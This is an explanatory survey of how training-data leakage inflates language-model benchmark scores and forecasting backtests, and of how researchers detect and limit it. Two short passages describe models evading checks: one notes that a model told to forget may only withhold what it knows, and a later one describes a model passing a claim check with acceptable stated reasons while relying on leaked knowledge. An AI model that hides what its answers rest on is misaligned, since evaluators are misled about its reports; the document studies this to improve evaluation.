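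Suppose a model has two parameters, and f rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first and by 1 for each unit increase in the second. Ignoring the adjustment, a document that pushes the parameters by (2, 0) has an influence of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so it makes the answer more likely. A document that pushes them by (−1, 1) has an influence of −2 and makes the answer less likely.

The calculation needs the training documents, so the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose training data is public. They chose 40 arXiv papers from that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one written question from each. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer. The source paper came first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions and 7 of the 40 written ones. It was in the top three for all of the fill-in-the-blank questions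 and a quarter of the written ones.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as clear recall of the papers for fill-in-the-blank questions and much weaker recall for written questions. The evidence for recall is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because a fill-in-the-blank question reproduces most of the abstract word for word. That shared text alone would make the question and the document push the parameters in similar directions. The ranking also does not show whether the model answered correctly. The result for written questions is harder to explain by shared wording. A random ranking would put the source paper first about once in 10,000 attempts, so seven times in 40 means that some link to the source often survived the rewriting. But 40 papers is a small sample, chosen because it was the most the researchers could process in a day on one graphics processor.

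### Does rewriting hide contamination or remove its benefit?

A smaller gap after rewriting has at least two explanations. Suppose a model solves 70% of old problems and 60% of new ones. If it solves 60% of both after rewriting, the rewriting has probably removed an advantage on the old problems. If it solves 70% of both, the rewriting has made the new problems easier, and any advantage from memory may remain. Evaluators therefore need the scores on old and new problems before and after rewriting, but the study reports only the gaps for Wikipedia.

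Zhang and Stadie prefer the first explanation. In their terms, rewriting reduces w, the share of the distance to the right answer that leaked information covers, and so reduces the gain. If they are right, the score on the rewritten problems is closer to the model's real ability, even though the originals are still in its training text. The rewritten problems would then be useful for measuring ability but misleading as a test of whether a developer trained on the benchmark, because rewriting removes the evidence.

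Rewriting test questions does not always remove the benefit of having trained on them, since training on rephrased questions has raised a model's score on the originals. A written question about a theorem may also keep some benefit, because the paper contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues caution that the training data may be contaminated even when scores do not fall. For example, the OLMo 2 papers were in the training data, but the written questions could seldom be traced back to them. They advise evaluators to combine date splits with other tests for contamination and to report how much scores change when the same problem is rewritten.

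### Planting answers in the training text

To check a method of measuring leakage, researchers need a model whose leakage they already know. Zhang and Stadie began with published results from Hubble, a set of language models that another group had trained for such experiments. One 8-billion-parameter model was trained on web text with benchmark questions and answers added, each a known number of times. A second model was trained on the same text without them. Adding a question once raised accuracy by about a point, and adding it 256 times raised accuracy by 40 points, after subtracting the small difference between the two models on questions that were not added.

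Hubble's questions have no dates, so they cannot be used to test whether a method confuses leakage with recency. Zhang and Stadie therefore made their own twins by further training two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on 95 million tokens of ordinary text mixed with invented news reports. The reports were about ForecastBench questions that resolved before a pretend cutoff of April 2026. One twin's reports stated the outcomes, while the other's covered the same subjects at the same length without the outcomes. Both twins gained recent background knowledge, but only the first had leakage.

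DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reports and DeepSeek-V3.2 checked them. The checking model had to answer the question correctly from the first version of a report and fail to answer it from the second. Zhang and Stadie took the 988 questions that the original model did not already answer confidently and correctly, and randomly assigned each one 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its report. They compared the twins' Brier scores, with a positive difference meaning that the planted outcomes helped.

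| Copies of each document | Hubble: gain in accuracy, in points | Forecasting twins: estimated w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 38.0 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 40.3 | not tested |

The difference between the forecasting twins was practically zero (−0.003) on questions with no planted report, about 0.01 with one copy of the report, 0.04 with 16 copies and 0.063 with 64. The control twin did better than the original model by 0.036 on the planted subjects, so the reports had supplied legitimate recent knowledge as intended.

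Next, Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump at the pretend cutoff, as an outside evaluator would. The jump was 0.052 for the twin with leakage and 0.012 for the clean twin, and the latter was not significant. At a false cutoff 120 days earlier, the estimate was −0.014, also not significant. The method therefore detected the planted leakage at the right date and did not falsely detect leakage in the clean twin.

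But the jump overstated the gain from leakage. The planted outcomes improved the older forecasts by 0.024 on average, less than half the jump of 0.052. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the twin with leakage towards "no". Its probability of "yes" fell by about 0.09 even on questions it had never seen in training. This bias made the later forecasts worse by a larger amount, because more than a third of the later questions resolved "yes", compared with fewer than a fifth of the older ones. Zhang and Stadie attribute 0.025 of the jump to memorised outcomes and 0.015 to this bias and other side effects. The remaining 0.012 also appeared in the clean twin. A jump in a real model is therefore a sign of contamination, but its size is a poor estimate of the gain on each question.

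The experiment also tested the formula for partial recall, gain = honest loss × w(2 − w). The predicted gain fell within the confidence interval for four of five difficulty groups with 16 copies, and for three of five with 64 copies. The formula predicted too large a gain on the hardest questions. With 64 copies, the observed gain rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

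Whether leakage helps most on hard questions depends on how difficulty is measured. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by the clean twin's error, which puts questions where that twin was merely unlucky into the hardest group. The other twin would tend to do better on these even without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie sorted by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, leakage helped about equally at every level of difficulty, with gains at 64 copies of 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the easiest third to the hardest.

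The rewording probe checks whether a model's errors rise and fall with its forecasts. It failed in its plain form because the twins were so overconfident that the result was negative at every dose. It gave the right answer only after the researchers corrected for overconfidence and subtracted the clean twin's result, and an outside evaluator seldom has a clean twin.

The twins are a demanding test of the methods, but they only partly resemble real models. All their leakage came from extra training at the end, on news reports written in a few repeated styles, while a real model learns outcomes from many sources during its main training. Hubble covers leakage during main training, but only for undated questions.

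### The same methods on frontier models

Zhang and Stadie then applied the jump test to DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Their controls were MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose January 2026 cutoffs are later than those of all four. They looked for a jump at each model's own cutoff and at the other three models' cutoffs, where there should be none. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff, with estimates ranging from −0.051 for GPT-5.4 to +0.034 for GPT-5.5. The only significant result among the 16 was a negative one for DeepSeek-V3.1 at another model's cutoff, which shows that such a table can contain a false alarm. The test is too weak to rule out modest leakage.

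They also compared five models with a control before and after July 2025, and found no significant leakage in any model after subtracting the control's change. For the main model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this is weak evidence against leakage, because its developer gives the cutoff only as 2026. Its training text may come from both before and after July 2025, and leakage that is equal in both periods cancels out.

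The only positive result on forecasts came from a different control. ForecastBench stores forecasts that models submitted before the events happened, so they cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with the stored forecasts of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's lead over the two older models fell by 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. When Zhang and Stadie departed from their original plan and kept only questions with similar forecasting periods, the lead fell by 0.108.

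This is inconclusive evidence of leakage in GPT-5.5. Only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff. False cutoffs produced jumps of up to 0.048, and the test with the other controls gave a jump of only 0.034 for the same model at the same date. The authors describe the result as a sign of contamination around the cutoff and do not accuse OpenAI of anything.

The method gave clearer results on LiveCodeBench. The pass rate of GPT-4o's August 2024 version dropped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff relative to newer models, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other five dates. In the rewriting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o's decline largely disappeared once the wording changed. Together, these results are what one would expect if GPT-4o's advantage on problems from before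 its cutoff came from having seen them, although the two studies used different selections of problems.

### Models with a chosen training cutoff

A developer who controls the training text can avoid leakage by using only text from before a chosen date. Training one model for each year also lets the developer measure how much future data helps. It may not help at all, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found for stock markets in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* That study used models trained on past series of stock returns to predict the next values in a series, rather than language models.

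Chen and colleagues compared forecasts from versions trained only up to the end of the year before the forecast with those from versions trained one to three years further. All the versions received the same past returns as input. With models trained on US data, the later versions made larger errors on US returns in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecasting period. The first extra year of training that included the period being forecast raised the error by 5.65 percentage points, measured against a simple forecast of the historical average. The previous year of training, which contained no future data, had lowered it by 0.72 points. Investors following the later versions' monthly forecasts would also have done worse. Training on global data gave more mixed results, with a small median improvement.

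The arithmetic of squared error explains how a model can change its forecasts a great deal without improving them. If the first forecast misses the outcome by e and the later version moves the forecast by r, the new squared error is

(e − r)² = e² − 2er + r²

The change helps only if 2er is larger than r² on average. Suppose the first forecast is 3 points too low. Raising it by 1 point reduces the squared error from 9 to 4, while lowering it by 1 point increases it to 16. If the later version moves in the right direction only half the time, the average squared error rises from 9 to 10.

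For return forecasts, this finding contradicts Zhang and Stadie's assumption that leakage never worsens the average score. The finding may not apply to language models, because a small model trained on noisy returns can hardly memorise what the market did in a particular month, whereas a language model may have read many articles about a crash.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They selected web pages by the date a crawler had saved them, because a page saved in 2015 cannot describe events of 2016. They then had the models classify 61,290 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and compared the answers with the next day's returns.

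With a model trained only up to the year before each headline, a rise of one standard deviation in the classification went with a return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). With the 2024 model for every year, the figure was 33.0. The researchers report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which comes from a regression on both models' classifications:

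return = constant + β₁ × earlier model + β₂ × (later model − earlier model)

The premium is based on β₂, which, as rearranging the terms shows, measures what the later model's classification adds when the earlier one is already known. A second model with the same cutoff would also classify some headlines differently, and its classifications would probably add something too. The premium therefore combines the effect of future knowledge with the gain from adding any second model. The simple rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is a safer guide to the size of the bias, although the 2024 model may also be slightly better in general.

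He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier series of such models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* and also found only modest bias when predicting returns from news. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions, with cutoffs from 1999 onward, and suggests measuring the bias by comparing these models with ordinary ones of similar size. That comparison also includes any difference in ability, so it can make the bias look larger, as a weak control model does.

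### What date-limited models lose in ability

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* that developers give up "very little" ability by excluding future text. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of dated web text. Their best model averaged 58.1% on seven standard tests of common sense and reading, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 of the same size.

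The table compares some date-limited models with ordinary ones on two tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage from four options, so guessing scores 25%. ARC-Easy contains multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.1% | 43.3% | Luo and colleagues |
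| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% | 55.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 or earlier | 1.55 billion | 48.8% | 50.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| PIT-4B | 2024 | 4 billion | 72.2% | 54.4% | Kelly and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2024 | 4 billion | 76.0% | 81.8% | Kelly and colleagues |

The gap between PIT-4B and Gemma is small on HellaSwag but 27 points on ARC-Easy. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the scale of training. An early cutoff cannot explain it, since both models have training text from 2024. In DatedGPT, the 2013 model averaged 39.4% on general tests and the 2024 model 41.8%, so ending the training data eleven years earlier made little difference.

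Going back a century is much harder, because less text survives and much of it is of poor quality. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, almost all from digitised books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Software had transcribed this material from scanned pages, and its errors made the models worse. With the same computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

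Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation, to find out how much of the remaining gap comes from the date of the training data. The twin did better on most tests. Removing questions that made no sense from a 1930 viewpoint cut the gap roughly in half, so the tests themselves caused much of talkie's apparent weakness.

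The style of the questions also affects scores. Luo and colleagues had a model rewrite HellaSwag passages about timeless subjects, such as cooking, in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. In any rewriting experiment, a modern model can lose points because the new style is unfamiliar, even if it has memorised nothing. Some of Qwen's loss could still be due to memorisation, because HellaSwag has been public since 2019.

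A model trained only on old text can know less about the past than a modern model. On the historical knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, the two versions of talkie scored 20.3% and 22.6%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2%. Modern training text contains far more history than the surviving books and newspapers of 1930 that talkie could learn from.

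### How certain the cutoff is

Text written after the cutoff can get into the training data even when a developer selects every document. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 dated events. Under the looser of two marking rules, talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, or about nine of 1,025, and the instruction-trained versions of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 0.3% and 0.6%. These rates are low partly because the models have limited knowledge overall. Under the same rule, the better TypewriterLM version showed knowledge of only 20.5% of the events before its cutoff.

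Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library catalogue dated each series by the year it began, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter. Levine and colleagues' model, talkie, also had leaks. An earlier version could name laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the final version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The researchers had filtered the text with a classifier trained to spot anachronisms, but it missed some. Both groups also tried to keep modern knowledge out when they taught the models to follow instructions, though talkie's later training used a current Claude model as a judge.

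Despite these leaks, testing a model with an early cutoff can give unusually clear evidence that it is generalising. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text short programming problems in Python, which dates from 1991. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved a small share of the problems, far fewer than web-trained models of the same design, and the share grew slowly with the computation used in training. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

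## Asking a model to forecast the past

Training a separate model for every past date is expensive, so most researchers run backtests on ordinary models. They choose a forecast date in the past so they can score the answers immediately. The alternative is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as forecasting contests do, and wait months or years for the outcomes. That is too slow for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a system this week.

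A backtest is valid only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how such information gets in through the choice of questions, the search results and the model's memory.

### Questions that give away the answer

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 might include it. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by then. A model that knows the date of the test can infer from the question's inclusion that the answer is "no", even if it doesn't know that she died.

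Paleka and colleagues found questions in published test sets that a model could answer without forecasting. One set covered outcomes from June 2023 to January 2024 and included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled that question so early. At least 3.8% of the questions in this set and at least 10% in another had this flaw. Evaluators can avoid it by including a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by the day of the test, but this leaves fewer questions.

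Researchers also write questions from old news reports, and journalists mostly report things that happened. One set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. The set also included altered questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Relying on news reports also leaves some questions out. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters write little about it afterwards, so a question about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero, is unlikely to enter the set, even though a forecaster could easily have faced it in 2024.

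### Search results from after the forecast date

Forecasters need recent news, so many backtests let the model search the web with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these filters work. The researchers took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google and from DuckDuckGo. The model gpt-oss-120b rated how much each page revealed about the answer. Its ratings matched those of human annotators exactly on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were small.

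About a third of the pages contained information from after the date. At least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page stated the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

Some pages had changed since publication. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. A box of related articles beside a 2016 article mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so rechecking the stated date would not have caught it. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A CNN timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answers the question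 of whether there would be one by 2024.

To measure the effect of leaks, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. Its average Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong evidence or the answer, so nearly all the gain from searching came from leaks. But the researchers had chosen these questions because at least one page stated the answer, so the average effect in a backtest would be smaller. The same model also rated the pages, so it may have misread a page the same way when rating it and when forecasting.

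Leaks are more common for earlier forecast dates because older pages have had longer to change. Among Google's results, 46% of pages leaked later information for forecast dates in 2021, compared with 27% for dates in 2025.

Search rankings can leak information about later events even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked high, although it became famous only during the pandemic. Google ranks old pages with today's software, which reflects what later became important. A simple word-matching search would avoid this, but it finds worse evidence.

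### What a model remembers about the economy

A model with date-limited search results can still use what it remembers from training. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on filling in missing words in the abstracts of scientific papers, using a date-limited Google search. One abstract was about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans. With the search limited to before 2008, the agent found nothing useful, reasoned that the work was not yet known at that date, and completed the abstract from memory.

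In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much economic data a model can memorize. They asked GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023, for figures, giving it only each figure's name and date.

| GPT-4o's answers | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Unemployment above or below 4%, share correct | 99.3% | 52.9% |
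| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Year of a day's Wall Street Journal headlines, share correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |

Asking GPT-4o to "predict" 2015 unemployment in a backtest is close to asking it to recall the number. Its memory was much weaker for obscure figures. When asked for month-end share prices since 1990, it was off by an average of 11% for the largest US companies and 25% for the smallest, and it often declined to answer about the smallest.

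The results after the cutoff are consistent with the model having no memory of the period, but they cover only 17 months, and the unemployment figures rest on 17 values. They also don't prove that GPT-4o knew nothing from after its cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told the same version of the model that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

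Some researchers try to keep a model from using its memory by masking the text, replacing names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders so that a model judging an old company report cannot tell whose it is. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements from companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. From one masked statement that mentioned little more than showrooms, backlogs and a tax change, GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It recognised all 74 of Apple's calls and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of them. It named the right company for 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones.

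Given a month of masked headlines about a company, the model named the right company 21% of the time for headlines from before its training cutoff and 29% of the time for headlines from after it, which it could not have seen. The model could evidently identify a company from familiarity with its business, without having memorised the headlines. This is still a problem for a backtest, because a model that identifies the company can then recall what happened to it. Masking works better on short texts. Given a single headline about one of the largest companies, the model named the right company 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

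A model's knowledge of later events does not affect some tasks on old text, such as extracting a name or a reported figure from a 2007 article. It can affect a judgment about whether the article is optimistic about housing, because a model that has read about the 2008 crash may interpret the same sentences as a warning.

### Instructions to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. When only the system message (the developer's standing instructions) set this limit, the model was right for 98% of the quarters after 2010 when judging whether growth exceeded 2.5%. When the user's message repeated the limit, the model declined to answer for 38 of those 51 quarters and answered correctly for nine of the other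 13.

Neither result shows what a model trained only on data up to 2010 would have forecast. A right answer could come from skill or memory. If the answer is wrong, the model may lack the information, or it may have the information and answer as if it didn't. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the answers alone cannot distinguish these cases. They extend the argument to extra training meant to make a model forget, since the model may learn to withhold the information instead of losing it.

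In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of instruction on three models from 2024. They first asked each model for the answer without a date limit, and tested for leaks only where it knew the answer. In one task, the models had to forecast a technology company's share price a year ahead, and an answer within 3% of the real price counted as a leak.

| Leak rate on share prices | Forecast date only | Told not to use later information | Told to think step by step | Asked to check its own answer |
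|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% | 79.7% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o's low rates came with much less sensible forecasts. The average distance between its forecasts and those of professional analysts rose from $72 with only a forecast date to $491 with the instruction. A model can pass this leak test by naming any price far from the real one, even an absurd one, so a low rate alone doesn't show success.

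On other tasks, models used later information even when told not to. In one test, they had to give the dates of unpredictable events, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, as of an earlier date. A forecaster without later information could only decline to answer. Despite the instruction, GPT-4o gave the exact date 38% of the time when the forecast date was a week before the event, and 3.5% of the time when it was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 98% and 72% of the time. When Liu and colleagues asked for notable research papers published before a given date, no prompt brought the leak rate below 38%.

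*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from making the model write something before it answers. In "self-recall", the model first states in a sentence that its knowledge ends at the forecast date. In "question-recall", it first lists relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The gains were largest on questions that don't mention a later event but whose answers depend on it. GPT-4o gave the right answer for the earlier date on 50.5% of these questions with a plain instruction and 66.4% with both kinds of recall. Telling it to think step by step reduced the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning brought up more facts from after the date.

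The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with forecast dates from zero to nine years before each event. The model succeeded 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both kinds of recall. The correct answer was always "no", so any prompt that makes a model more inclined to say "no" would raise this score. Even a 10% failure rate leaves many contaminated answers in a backtest of a thousand questions.

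### Checking the date of each claim

An evaluator can check what the model writes instead of trusting it to obey. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces a system for this called TimeSPEC. The model first searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasons. The system then splits the reasons into single factual claims and, where necessary, searches for the date when each became public. If any claim became public too late, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which go through the same check. The model makes its final forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

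A late claim matters more if the forecast depends on it, so the researchers weight each claim by its influence. The weight φ is the average change in the forecast's score from adding that claim, over all the orders in which one could add the claims. Then

leakage = (sum of |φ| for late claims) / (sum of |φ| for all claims)

Suppose a forecast rests on three claims with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first uses information from after the forecast date. The weighted leakage is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%, although only one of the three claims leaked.

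On 1,942 questions that resolved before its cutoff, Qwen3.5-35B had 5.2% leakage and a Brier score of 0.195 when it was only instructed to respect the date. Date-filtered search improved the Brier score to 0.146 but raised leakage to 13.1%. TimeSPEC reduced leakage to 1.8%, with a Brier score of 0.161. Three models were also tested on 827 questions that resolved after all their cutoffs, so none could remember the outcomes. Leakage with date-filtered search was still 17% to 19%, which confirms that search itself causes leakage.

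TimeSPEC reduced accuracy by very different amounts on different tasks. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, with leakage in brackets.

| Task, with Qwen3.5-35B | Date instruction only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank five shares by six-month return | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Predict a basketball player's new salary | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
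| Predict a US Supreme Court ruling | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

A random ranking of the shares would score 0.5 on average, so TimeSPEC removed about half of the model's advantage over chance with search. The forecast date was 1 December 2019 and the returns ran to June 2020. China alerted the World Health Organization to the new coronavirus only on 31 December, so an honest forecaster could not have read anything that showed which companies the pandemic would hurt. Any knowledge of 2020 was therefore very useful. The researchers chose this period to make the task sensitive to leaks, and the score would probably fall less over an ordinary six months.

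For the Supreme Court, the forecast date fell between the oral argument and the decision. The precedents, briefs and arguments were already public, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that later information would have helped the model little. This can't be the whole explanation for the small effect of removing leaks. The legal score is one minus the Brier score, so the model's Brier score was about 0.18, whereas a model that remembered the rulings would have scored close to zero. Qwen probably recalled few of them. The formula for partial recall implies that removing leaks lowers the score only slightly if either the forecast without leaks is already good or the model remembers little, and both seem to have contributed to the legal result.

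In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained models to avoid late claims. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated claims. If any answer contains a late claim, the reward for each answer is exp(−0.5 × its number of late claims), which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. The training rewards accurate forecasts only when no answer in the group contains a late claim, so the model can't make up for a leak with a better forecast.

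After this training, the proportion of late claims in Qwen3.5-35B's share rankings fell from 12.7% to 2.4%, and its score fell from 0.690 to 0.630. On legal cases, the proportion fell from 2.1% to 0.6%, and the score rose from 0.675 to 0.741. The researchers also tested the model without this training on events from after February 2026, which it could not remember, and it scored 0.497 on share rankings, no better than chance. They take the gap between 0.630 and 0.497 as evidence of forecasting skill, but leftover memory would explain it at least as well.

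Both systems check only the claims that a model writes down. A model trained on text about the pandemic can use that information to rank airlines last, justify the ranking by citing their debts in 2019, and have every claim pass. TEMPO may even encourage this, because its training questions are about events that the model's training data could have covered, and once the written claims pass, it rewards accuracy whatever its source. A low leakage rate is therefore good evidence about the model's stated reasons but weaker evidence about what produced the forecast.

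### A closed archive and a rule for excluding questions

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) deals with search and memory separately. For search, it replaces the live web with an archive of 14,141 articles collected in advance and hides every article dated on or after the forecast date. This filter relies on each article's timestamp, so a page edited between that date and its collection could still leak later information. But the archive is fixed, so anyone can repeat the test later with the same evidence.

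To control for memory, the study excludes any combination of model and question if the question's forecast period began before the model's training cutoff. This is stricter than requiring only that the outcome come after the cutoff, which would allow questions that people may already have been discussing before the cutoff. The rule removed 195 of the 720 combinations of six models and 120 questions.

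The rule makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which has a cutoff of August 2025. Without search, the model answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly but only 52.7% of those that remained after exclusion. These percentages imply that 55 questions remained and that the model answered about 83% of the 65 excluded ones correctly. Recency or easier questions may explain some of that difference. The rule also makes the score less precise, since 55 questions give a margin of error of about 13 points.

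On the remaining combinations, searching the archive raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Clean pages had not helped in the study by El Lahib and colleagues, but that study set the forecast date to the day each question opened. Chi and colleagues set it halfway between the opening and the outcome, when reporters had written more on the subject.

### A backtest across the training cutoff

If a backtest's results depend on the model's memory, they should get worse when the outcomes fall after its training cutoff. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, found a case where they didn't. Mao gave GPT-4.1 astronomy abstracts published up to a forecast date and had it propose research questions. GPT-4.1 then judged whether astronomers had since answered each question, based on the eight most similar later papers. Its training data ends in June 2024, so that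 data could have included the later papers for forecast dates in 2010, 2015 and 2020, but not for 2024.

Astronomers had answered 14.7% of the model's questions from the first three dates and 16.0% of those from the last. The share also changed little for questions that a program built from randomly chosen papers, from 7.3% to 6.0%, so there is no sign that a change in the literature was hiding a fall in the model's share. Mao attributes the result to the model's questions being too broad for memory to help. In a larger test with the 2020 date, only 5% of the questions named a particular object, such as a planet.

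Mao also wrote a program that searched the earlier papers for pairs that disagreed about the same object, and used GPT-4.1 only to phrase each disagreement as a question. Astronomers answered about 30% of the questions from the first three dates and 32% of those from the last. In both periods, later papers overturned the claim behind about 10% of the questions. The program has no memory of later discoveries, so these results are better evidence of foresight than the model's score alone.

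The results are still imprecise. With 50 questions from each system for the 2024 date, the margin of error on the 1.3-point change in the model's answered rate is about 12 points. The judging was also unreliable. Two human annotators agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa of 0.17), and when Mao showed GPT-4.1 papers retrieved for a different question, it still judged that they addressed the original question 20% of the time. Such errors tend to make systems and periods look alike, which makes a flat result more likely.

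### What a backtest score means

The most trustworthy backtest uses questions that opened after the model's release and evidence archived before the outcomes. Its score estimates how well the system forecasts that kind of question, but only over one period of history. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 that predicts US politics in 2025. If it assumes that one candidate will win the 2024 election and bases every other forecast on that, it has about an even chance of scoring very well. Because the forecasts all depend on one election, a hundred of them provide little more evidence of skill than one would.

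A model that matches human forecasters may only be copying them, so comparisons with people need to check for this too. Forecasting sites publish their users' predictions, which can appear in a model's training text or search results. On the site Manifold, for example, people have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

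If a model is tested on events from before its training cutoff and isn't told to forget them, evaluators can reasonably treat its score as an upper limit on its skill on those questions, provided that leaks help more than they mislead. If it is told to forget them, the score may be too high because of leaks, or too low because the model acts as a worse forecaster than it is. A developer can therefore use old events, without that instruction, to rule out a system that forecasts badly even when it may know the answers, but needs events from after the release to show that a system forecasts well.

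## Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same tasks

When one model outscores another on a dated benchmark, it may be more capable or it may have read more of the answers. Tasks dated between the two models' training cutoffs help to tell which, because only the model with the later cutoff could have read their answers in training. If recall produces that model's lead, the lead should be largest on those tasks and shrink on tasks dated after both cutoffs. Fezzi, whose audit of cancer trials relies on this comparison, calls it a window test:

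window statistic = (lead on tasks dated between the cutoffs) − (lead on tasks dated after both)

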